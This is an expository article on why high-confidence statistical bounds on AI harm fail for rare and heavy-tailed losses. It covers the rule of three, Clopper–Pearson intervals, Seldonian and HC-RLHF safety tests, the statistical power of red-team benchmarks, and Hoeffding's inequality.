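# Why high-confidence safety bounds fail for rare and heavy-tailed harms

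## What a high-confidence bound on harm says

A high-confidence safety bound is a number calculated from test results that should be higher than the true level of harm a system causes. For example, a tester might claim, "with 95% confidence, this assistant causes less than $50 of harm per session on average." Medical statisticians have used such statements for decades. Machine learning researchers now build training methods around them, in which a model is released to users only if its bound is low enough.

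The approach works well for harms that are frequent and of moderate size. A call centre, for example, can find out in an afternoon how often its software misroutes callers. For harms that almost never happen, or that could be far larger than anything the test produced, the calculation tends to give a bound that is either too large to be useful or small but wrong.

### Loss, harm rate and the bound

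A *session* is one unit of use, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a task that an agent carries out from start to finish. The *loss* of a session measures how much harm it did, and is zero if it did none. The *harm rate* is the probability that a session causes the harm in question, whatever its size. The *average loss* is the mean loss per session over all the use the system would get. If every harm has the same size, the average loss is the harm rate multiplied by that size.

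Suppose an assistant handles payments for small firms. In one session out of 100,000, it sends a firm's money to a fraudster and causes $1,000,000 of harm. The other sessions cause no harm, so the average loss is $10 a session. The developer does not know this and tests the assistant on 10,000 sessions. The probability that none of them goes wrong is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90.5%, in which case the developer gets a *clean test*, meaning a test in which nobody observes the harm.

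| Harms in the test | Share of such tests | Average loss in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | $0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | $100 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | $200 or more |

No row is close to the true figure of $10. The test average is right only in that the zeros and the hundreds average $10 over very many tests.

These percentages assume *independent sampling*, which means the developer draws each session separately from the population of sessions that real users will generate, and no session influences another. Ten thousand light rewordings of fifty prompts would not qualify. Sampling from the same population is also a strict requirement. For example, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a certificate for the error of a model that monitors another model's output. The certificate holds while the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure, system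 prompt and mix of incoming prompts stay the same. If a change at deployment alters the mix of cases, the developer has to compute the certificate again.

An *upper confidence bound* is a rule that turns test data into a number U. Write μ for the true average loss. The rule has *error probability* δ if

Pr(μ ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

and 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. The random quantity in this formula is U, because another test would have produced another U. The average loss μ is fixed, though unknown. How often U really lands at or above μ over repeated tests is the rule's *coverage*. The definition that *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* takes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman contains a demand that is easy to overlook: the coverage has to hold for all possible values of the unknown quantity. A rule that does well on systems with frequent small harms and badly on the payment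 assistant does not have 95% coverage, since the developer cannot tell beforehand which kind of system is on the bench.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the developer's bound comes out at $50. The 95% describes how the rule that produced this bound performs over many tests, not the chance that this assistant's average loss is below $50. The assistant's average loss is a fixed amount, $10, so the bound is correct, though the same bound would be wrong for an assistant with an average loss of $80.

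This mistake is number 19 in the list of misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The paper explains that a computed interval contains the truth with a frequency of either 100% or 0%. The 95% is how often intervals from very many studies would contain the truth if every assumption behind the calculation held in all of them. Even some people who write about the misreading commit it. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* cites a 1999 article that gave as the correct interpretation that an interval shows where the true mean "is likely to reside".

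A developer who wants a probability about this particular assistant needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each level of harm was before the test. For a harm that no test has ever produced, that probability will depend mostly on the prior.

### Vacuous bounds and invalid bounds

A bound can fail in two ways, as two deliberately bad rules for the payment assistant illustrate. One developer reports $1,000,000 regardless of the test result. This rule has perfect coverage, but its bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is valid but too loose to inform any decision. Another developer reports the test average, which after a clean test is $0, below the true value of $10. Since 90.5% of tests are clean, the rule's coverage is 9.5%. If the developer advertises it as 95%, the bound is *invalid*.

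An invalid bound is worse than a valid one that is too loose to be useful, because readers can't see the fault. They would recognize at once that an average-loss bound of $1,000,000 a session is uninformative, but they would take an invalid bound of $0 for an excellent result.

The payment assistant also shows why it is hard to avoid both. Any rule with 95% coverage must report at least $10 after a clean test, since otherwise it would fail nine times in ten. But a clean test contains only 10,000 zeros, so the rule can't get $10 or $1,000,000 from the data. It has to rely on an assumption about how bad a session could be, and if that assumption allows for very large losses, the bound will be very large too.

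Lower bounds can be vacuous too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concerns upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. For models with safety training, ordinary sampling typically yields a lower bound of zero, which is true of any system, because harmful answers are so improbable that the sample contains none.

### Rare harm, unlimited harm and heavy tails

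People often use "tail risk" for several difficulties that have different causes. The payment assistant has only one of them, which is that its harm is *rare*. When the harm occurs, it is always $1,000,000, and a developer might well know this from the payment limit on the account. But a test of practical length will probably not include an instance of it.

By contrast, a trading agent that loses a little money in most sessions produces plenty of data on its losses, but perhaps nobody can name the most it could lose. When harm has *no known maximum*, any bound whose formula starts from the largest possible loss cannot be used, however long the test. But if the probability of a loss falls off exponentially with its size, the test average will usually still be close to the true average, even though losses have no maximum.

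A *heavy tail* is what makes the average itself treacherous. The term covers distributions whose extreme values fade more slowly than exponentially, so that a few of them can dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. For losses that start at some minimum m,

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a for x ≥ m.

The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Other heavy-tailed distributions follow the same law only approximately, and only for large x. With a minimum loss of $1,000 and a = 1.5, the mean loss is $3,000 and one loss in 1,000 exceeds $100,000. If the losses followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, fewer than one in a hundred trillion would exceed $100,000.

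| Tail index a | Mean | Variance | Share of the average from the worst 1 loss in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | 1% |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 10% |
| 1.1 | finite | infinite | 53% |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | no finite average exists |

At a = 1.1, a test with a few hundred harms in it will most likely miss the events that account for half of the average, so the developer gets too low a figure despite having plenty of data. For a ≤ 2 the variance is infinite, so the usual methods of estimating an average's uncertainty from the spread of the sample are no longer justified. For a ≤ 1 there is no finite average to bound, and the test average tends to keep climbing as the test gets longer. Real losses are finite, because the world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, but that limit doesn't help the person running the test if no test comes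 near it.

A single system can have all of these problems at once. It still matters which ones are present, because a longer test helps with rarity but does not establish a maximum harm.

### The Seldonian framework

The best-known way of putting such a bound to work in machine learning comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, who had circulated the idea two years earlier as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). They named it after Hari Seldon, a character of Isaac Asimov's who deals in probabilistic predictions. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and an error probability δ. The designer must then produce a training algorithm a which, given random data D, satisfies

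Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model, looking for one that performs well and seems likely to pass a *safety test*. It then runs that test on the other part by computing an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user might keep the old system or gather more data.

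The data are split because selecting and testing a model on the same data invalidates the bound. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a developer checks many candidates against the same data and keeps one that passes, the chance of ending up with an unsafe model can be as high as δ times the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05 and twenty candidates, that limit reaches 1, so the guarantee is worthless. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. Estimating the risk of every candidate and choosing the boldest one that still looks safe favours estimates that happen to be too low. The paper's method calibrates a new model against data from an older one with a safe record, and its guarantee covers losses that have an upper limit.

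In the Seldonian formula, as with any confidence bound, the probability is over data sets. If someone drew many complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about a share δ of the runs would return an unsafe model. Thomas and colleagues considered requiring a high probability that the chosen model is safe, but rejected this as meaningless because a given model either is safe or is not. The share of *released* models that are unsafe can be much higher than δ. For example, if an industry runs safety tests on 1,000 candidates with δ = 0.05, and 900 of them are unsafe, the tests may pass 45 of the 900. If all 100 safe ones also pass, then 45 of the 145 released models, or 31%, are unsafe, even though every test met its guarantee. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the formula trivially, because that output counts as safe.

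Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "Seldonian" for algorithms whose bounds hold without relying on false assumptions. Algorithms that use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for losses with a known range, can meet that standard but may need an impractical amount of data. Student's t-test gives tighter bounds by assuming that the sample average is normally distributed, which is usually only approximately true, so they call algorithms that rely on it "quasi-Seldonian". They add that declaring such an algorithm applicable only where the normality assumption holds does not make it Seldonian if real problems will satisfy the assumption only approximately.

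Their main safety experiment tested insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm had to improve the dosing policy without making low blood sugar more prevalent. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more prevalent, while a standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm could safely improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. This result is encouraging for a harm that appears in a few months of daily records, but we can infer little from it about a harm that would appear only once in centuries of such records.

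### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

The framework reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and score answers accordingly, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the score into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. Annotators marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The model that predicts cost was also trained on these labels, so that safe answers would have a cost below zero and unsafe answers a cost above zero. The paper first requires a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt, but because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, it limits the average cost instead.

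Chittepu, Metevier, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, kept the limit on the average and added a Seldonian safety test. They applied their method, HC-RLHF, to three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. During training they held down the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and they inflated that multiple because training reuses the same data. They then ran the safety test on the finished candidate, using 4,000 held-out data points and δ = 0.1 (90% confidence).

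The test uses Student's t. Its bound is the sample's average cost plus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of data points and t comes from a table. With n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, the added margin is about 2% of a standard deviation. An appendix gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires a smallest and a largest possible cost. The proof of the main guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues defend this as a reasonable approximation for large samples, but for rare, large losses it can fail badly even with thousands of data points. HC-RLHF with the t-test is quasi-Seldonian under the 2019 paper's naming rule.

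To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, with training sets of 1,000 resampled from a larger pool. No run returned an unsafe model. A method that failed one time in ten would succeed in all 30 runs about 4% of the time, so at face value the result supports δ = 0.1 but not a much smaller δ. It shouldn't be given more weight than that, because no candidate was unsafe and all of them passed the safety test. A test that approved every model would have produced the same result.

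A second experiment tested five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12, with 72,000 training items and Llama 3.2-3B. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. A GPT-4-class model also compared the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts for harmlessness. It preferred HC-RLHF in 46 cases and Safe RLHF in 29, and the rest were ties. HC-RLHF seems to produce somewhat better-behaved models than Safe RLHF, its predecessor.

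The bound applies only to the average cost, so it guarantees less than "safe" suggests. The cost model still classified 1% to 3% of the trained models' answers as unsafe. Costs can also be negative, so very harmless answers offset harmful ones. Suppose ordinary answers have an average cost of −5 and one answer in 100,000 is catastrophic. That answer would need a cost of about 500,000 to raise the average to zero, whereas the experimenters set limits from 0 to −12 on the same scale.

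The cost model could hardly assign such a figure, because it learns from pairwise comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choices, a gap of 3 between two costs means that annotators would pick the higher-cost answer as the more harmful one about 95% of the time. The gap measures how reliably people agree on which answer is worse. An insult and a workable plan for poisoning a reservoir may therefore differ by only a few points, since a gap of that size already means that almost all annotators agree.

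The zero point is also unreliable. Safe RLHF used extra terms to tie zero to the safety labels, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out. The cost model's training objective now depends only on differences between costs, so adding ten to every cost would leave the objective unchanged but could turn a passing model into a failing one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that restoring the labels would not be enough, because Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords. It scored a refusal as unsafe when the refusal contained the words "dangerous and unethical", and harmful answers that avoid such words can pass. A confidence bound accounts for chance in the selection of test items, but not for errors in the cost model.

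Low average costs and bad extremes also occur together in practice. In the robot-navigation-style tasks of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), one standard method kept its mean cost at 19, under a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The lead author of HC-RLHF has since moved away from limits on the average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that such limits miss heavy tails and rare catastrophic events. They instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, aiming to make the new model no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. However, they estimate both distributions from sampled answers, so a harmful answer that occurs once in 100,000 times must appear in the sample before it can count against the model.

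## How many clean tests a low harm rate needs

The harm rate is the easiest quantity to bound, because the tester only has to record whether each session caused the harm. If the sessions are independent, the number of sessions and the number that caused harm contain all the information the test provides about the rate.

### The zero-failure bound

With a harm rate of p, a test of n sessions is clean with probability (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the payment assistant's 90.5%. The higher the harm rate, the less probable a clean test. To get an upper confidence bound, the tester looks for the rate U at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly δ:

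(1 − U)^n = δ, and therefore U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

After a clean test, the tester reports U as an upper bound on the harm rate. The report is correct if the true rate is at or below U. If the true rate is above U, the report is wrong, but the probability of a clean test, and therefore of this mistake, is less than δ.

For small rates, U is very close to −ln(δ)/n. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so after n clean sessions the harm rate is at most about 3/n (the *rule of three*). At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it does not happen. The paper credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and advises using it when there are more than 30 patients.

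For the payment assistant, 10,000 clean sessions give a bound of about 1 in 3,300. The true rate is 1 in 100,000, so the bound is correct but thirty times higher than the true rate. Smaller tests give much looser bounds. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), practitioners are often advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied test cases. Even if 50 cases were a random sample of real sessions, a clean result would only bound the harm rate at 5.8%.

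| Harm rate to rule out | Clean sessions at 95% | Clean sessions at 99% | Total sessions at 95% if one causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

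Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more sessions, but showing that the harm rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. At one session per second, the 95% test in the last row would take 95 years.

### Tests with one or more failures

The same reasoning works when the test contains harms. If k of the n sessions caused harm, the bound is the rate U at which a test would show k or fewer harms with probability δ:

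Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sessions out of n. This is the upper end of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which dates from 1934. For rare harms it comes to about 4.7/n after one harm, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. Its coverage is at least 1 − δ at every harm rate, and usually somewhat higher, because harms come in whole numbers and the bound can only move in jumps. For rare harms it is also much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same counts.

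Many papers give a two-sided interval, which uses half of δ for a lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* does this, so its upper bound at 95% confidence after a clean test is 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Anyone comparing two published bounds has to check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

What a bound means also depends on what the tester counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 test prompts, and 4 prompts had at least one answer that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for that share of prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, and the one-sided upper bound is 2.8%. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so these figures bound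 the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer but can't be used to work out how often a user would receive one.

### The chance of passing

A test that dangerous systems rarely pass may also fail most safe ones. Suppose a regulator requires a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, and the developer must show this by completing 2,995 sessions without a harm. A system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, and a system with half that harm rate passes only 22% of the time. A system with a harm rate s times lower than the limit passes with probability 0.05^(1/s). To pass 90% of the time, a system must be about 28 times safer than the limit, with a harm rate near 1 in 28,000. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system exceeds the limit.

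The developer can improve the odds by running a longer test and allowing some harms in it. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives the lengths for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence:

| Harms allowed | Sessions needed | How many times safer than the limit a system must be to pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 28 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 8.9 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 3.3 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 2.4 |
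| 17 | about 25,500 | 2.0 |

The developer must fix the number of allowed harms before the test. The method suits harms that a company can tolerate in testing, such as a rude answer or a small billing error. No regulator will license a system that caused a fatal harm 17 times in testing, whatever the bound.

### Patches and repeated attempts

In practice, a developer who finds a serious failure fixes it, and the count of clean sessions then goes back to zero. The formulas assume one harm rate for all n sessions, and the patched system may have a different one. The earlier clean sessions would still be good evidence if the patch removed the fault and changed nothing else, but the developer seldom knows that it did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.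 They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

Restarting the count after a failure may even be too lenient. Littlewood and Wright (1997) found this in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, which considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to handle about 4,600 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that it would fail less than once per 1,000 demands. One proposal was to treat repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure, which is a sign that the software may be poor, although it also gives no credit for the demands handled correctly beforehand.

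Littlewood and Wright instead counted all the evidence from before and after a failure, using a Bayesian calculation that initially treated all failure rates as equally plausible. One failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635, and two raise it to 8,402. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software has to handle 5,635 more without fault. If it comes on the last demand of the first test, 2,033 more are enough. They disliked that second result and preferred to set the requirement as a probability of future success, such as a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 demands. That version also starts with 4,602 clean demands, but any failure, even on the last one, makes the next test longer than the first.

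Both rules assume that a repair leaves the software no worse than before, and Littlewood and Wright admit that this is not cautious enough. The assumption is even harder to defend for a language model, since further training can change its answers to prompts unrelated to the fault. A prudent tester would count only sessions run after the last repair. If the failure came early, the tester would also require more of these sessions than the original test did.

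A related mistake is to keep testing until a clean run turns up. Suppose a developer stops testing as soon as 2,995 sessions in a row have been clean. A system that harms one session in 1,000 will reach that point after 19,000 sessions on average, and one that harms two in 1,000 will reach it after about 200,000. Automated testing makes either number feasible. Every system with a harm rate below 100% passes eventually, so the clean run proves nothing about the rate unless the developer also reports the sessions that came before it.

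Testers who want to decide when to stop during testing can use bounds that allow it. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one designed to hold at all sample sizes at once, so it should remain valid whenever they stop. For rare harms, this bound requires many more samples than a test of fixed length. It would need about 32,000 clean samples to get below 1 in 100, compared with 299 for the fixed-length test.

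*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* uses *e-values*, which can require far fewer sessions. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the tester might keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by about 1.0005 after every clean session and halve it after every harm. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can certify the system as soon as the score reaches 20. With no harms this takes about 6,000 sessions, twice the length of the fixed test, and every harm adds about 1,400 more.

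Some Bayesians would say that no such precaution is necessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and the data, not on the tester's stopping rule. But a developer who reports only the last clean run leaves out data that a Bayesian analysis also requires. None of these methods covers a system that changes during the test.

### Several kinds of harm at once

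Most developers want to rule out more than one kind of harm. Safe RLHF, for example, had annotators use 14 harm categories. Suppose a developer tests each of 14 categories with a separate set of 2,995 prompts and certifies every category in which no prompt produces harm. If all 14 harm rates are just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of categories. Each category then needs about 5,630 prompts with no harm, 1.9 times the original 2,995. With 100 categories, each would need 2.5 times the original number.

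The extra testing is modest, but a clean result in every category is hard to achieve. Even with the original 2,995 prompts per category, a system whose harm rate is 1/28 of the limit in all 14 categories would have only a 23% chance of completing the tests without a harm.

If each session can be checked for every kind of harm, the developer can count harm in any of the 14 categories as a single event. After n clean sessions, the bound on the combined rate is 3/n, which also covers each category by itself. Adding up 14 separate bounds would instead give 42/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns surgeons and other decision makers that the pessimism in each rule-of-three figure compounds when they combine several.

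### The argument from aircraft and reactor software

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini listed targets from the early 1990s, including fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners and a failure probability below 10^-12 per hour for a processor used in urban trains. Even the aircraft target leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

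They then calculated how much failure-free running would justify belief in such a figure. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the software survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. An observer must therefore have already seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect even odds that the system will survive another billion.

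In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight implies one failure in 10^10 hours on average, or 1.14 million years for a single test unit. With 10,000 units running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli allowed a 5% risk of rejecting software that meets the target and a risk of about 1% of accepting software ten times worse. Their test has to continue until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units. A clean test at 95% confidence would need the same total across all units, 3 × 10^10 hours.

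Both papers examine ways to avoid needing so many tests. Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to the next failure rose slightly less than fourfold. They cite evidence from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

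Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm that the failures are independent. If the versions really failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

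The remaining confidence has to come from before the test, from the quality of the design or the developer's past record. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but they show that an observer who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, and will test for only a thousand, must already believe in roughly that median before testing starts. They advised designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time followed this approach. They never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand, so other protection had to provide any further reduction in risk.

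Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their conclusion after 20 years and found it still valid, though they stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster and far cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But the longer the test, the more its result depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that decides what counts as a failure can be trusted.

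Detection errors are a serious problem for tests of language models, in which another model often judges the answers. If the judge misses half of all harms, 3 million sessions that it passes as clean support an upper limit on the harm rate of 1 in 500,000 rather than 1 in a million. If it also raises a false alarm on one harmless session in 10,000, someone has to review about 300 false alarms before calling the test clean.

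### What a red-team benchmark can certify

Developers often test a model on a benchmark of hostile prompts and report how many produced a harmful answer. Kaur applies the zero-failure formula to such benchmarks and rejects the view that they are close to worthless. The central quantity is *false certification*, the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answer in n prompts:

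| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

For a harm as common as 1 in 100, it takes 299 clean prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. Seven of the eight benchmarks that Kaur audited are at least that long. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 hostile prompts, bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

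Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With p = 1% and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, this is 0.073. A reader who started from even odds should now favour the acceptable rate by about 14 to 1. It takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds of the elevated rate, 458 to divide them by ten and 915 to divide them by 100. The reduction needed depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. That regulator should ask for the hundredfold reduction. For a harm this common, that takes 915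 prompts, which a developer can easily run.

A developer can certify a low harm rate without a perfect score. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get through AdvBench without a harmful answer only 7% of the time. But it would have a 90% chance of passing a test of about 2,550 prompts that allows up to 17 harmful answers, and passing that test is also enough to certify a harm rate below 1%. A sound certificate is therefore practical for insults, bad advice and other ordinary unsafe answers, provided the prompts are independent and resemble the use that the developer's claim covers.

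The same benchmark is nearly useless for harms that are a hundred times rarer. At an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which should change hardly anyone's opinion. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a developer could practically run. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even that many clean prompts cannot halve the odds that the rate is elevated. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and automated testing may raise it, but the number of prompts required will still grow in inverse proportion to the harm's rate.

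When harms are rare enough, a single observed harm is more informative than a clean result. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean result lowers the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 1.3, while one harm raises them by a factor of 1.5. The two are equally informative at an elevated rate of about 1 in 750, and this rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Kaur writes that at higher rates, a clean result outweighs a single harm.

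That is true of the size of the shift but can mislead about its direction. If the elevated rate is above about 1 in 375, one harm in 520 prompts is fewer than that rate predicts, so it also favours the acceptable rate. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, a clean result moves the odds 14-fold towards safety, and a single harm still moves them 7-fold towards safety.

The audit of the eight benchmarks compares their sizes with these requirements. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them on any model, so the results describe the benchmarks' size, not their quality. Two of the eight do not measure how readily a model produces harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses needlessly, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

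With that reservation, the audit shows that comparing two models is harder than certifying one. AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and SafetyBench, the longest benchmark with 2,100 questions, has a 59% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. For rare harms, Kaur puts the shortfall at three orders of magnitude. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the 5% standard requires about 300,000 clean prompts, which is 1,200 times the length of XSTest, 576 times that of AdvBench and 143 times that of SafetyBench. Kaur's estimate therefore fits the shorter benchmarks better than SafetyBench.

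Besides running more prompts, skilled testers can gather evidence through a campaign in which each attempt builds on the last. Suppose such a campaign finds the harm in 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, as would about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not results from a real campaign. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attempts depend on one another.

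To learn how often a test campaign flags dangerous models and how often it flags acceptable ones, a developer has to run it on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. If a campaign flags 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, finding nothing provides no evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Kaur found that developers often build dangerous reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

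## Bounding average harm when the worst case is known

A harm rate gives a $50 mistake and a $1,000,000 theft equal weight. To bound the average loss, a developer also has to account for the size of harms, including sizes that didn't occur in the test. The standard methods do this by assuming no session can cost more than a known amount M. For the payment assistant, M is $1,000,000, the payment limit on the accounts it handles.

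### Hoeffding's inequality

The best-known bound of this kind comes from a 1963 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Suppose the n sessions are independent and every loss lies between 0 and M. Write X̄ for the test average and μ for the true average. Then for any t > 0,

Pr(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

The left side is the probability that the test average falls short of the true average by t or more. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for t gives an upper confidence bound:

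U = X̄ + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof follows a general recipe known as the Chernoff method. Take any λ > 0. The shortfall μ − X̄ is at least t exactly when exp(λn(μ − X̄)) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with mean A reaches the value B with probability at most A/B, so

Pr(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λn(μ − X̄))].

Because the sessions are independent, the expectation on the right splits into n factors, one per session. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²M²/8) for every distribution of losses between 0 and M. The right side is then at most exp(−λnt + nλ²M²/8). This bound is smallest at λ = 4t/M², where it equals exp(−2nt²/M²).

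The step that introduces λ²M²/8 discards the information that harm is rare. For small λ, each factor depends mainly on the variance of the loss, and the largest possible variance for a loss between 0 and M is M²/4. A system has that variance only if each session is equally likely to cause no harm or the worst possible harm. Hoeffding's inequality uses this maximum variance for every system. The payment assistant's losses have a variance about 25,000 times smaller, but its margin is the same. The margin depends on M but not on the harm rate, which affects only the test average X̄.

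### The payment assistant after a clean test

With 10,000 clean sessions and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound on the assistant's average loss is about $12,200, but the true average is $10. The test result hardly affects the bound, which would have been $12,300 if one session had ended in a $1,000,000 theft.

Lengthening the test shrinks the margin slowly, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Reducing it to $10 takes about 15 billion sessions. A test that long would contain about 150,000 thefts, and its average harm would be close to $10 per session, so the bound would be about $20.

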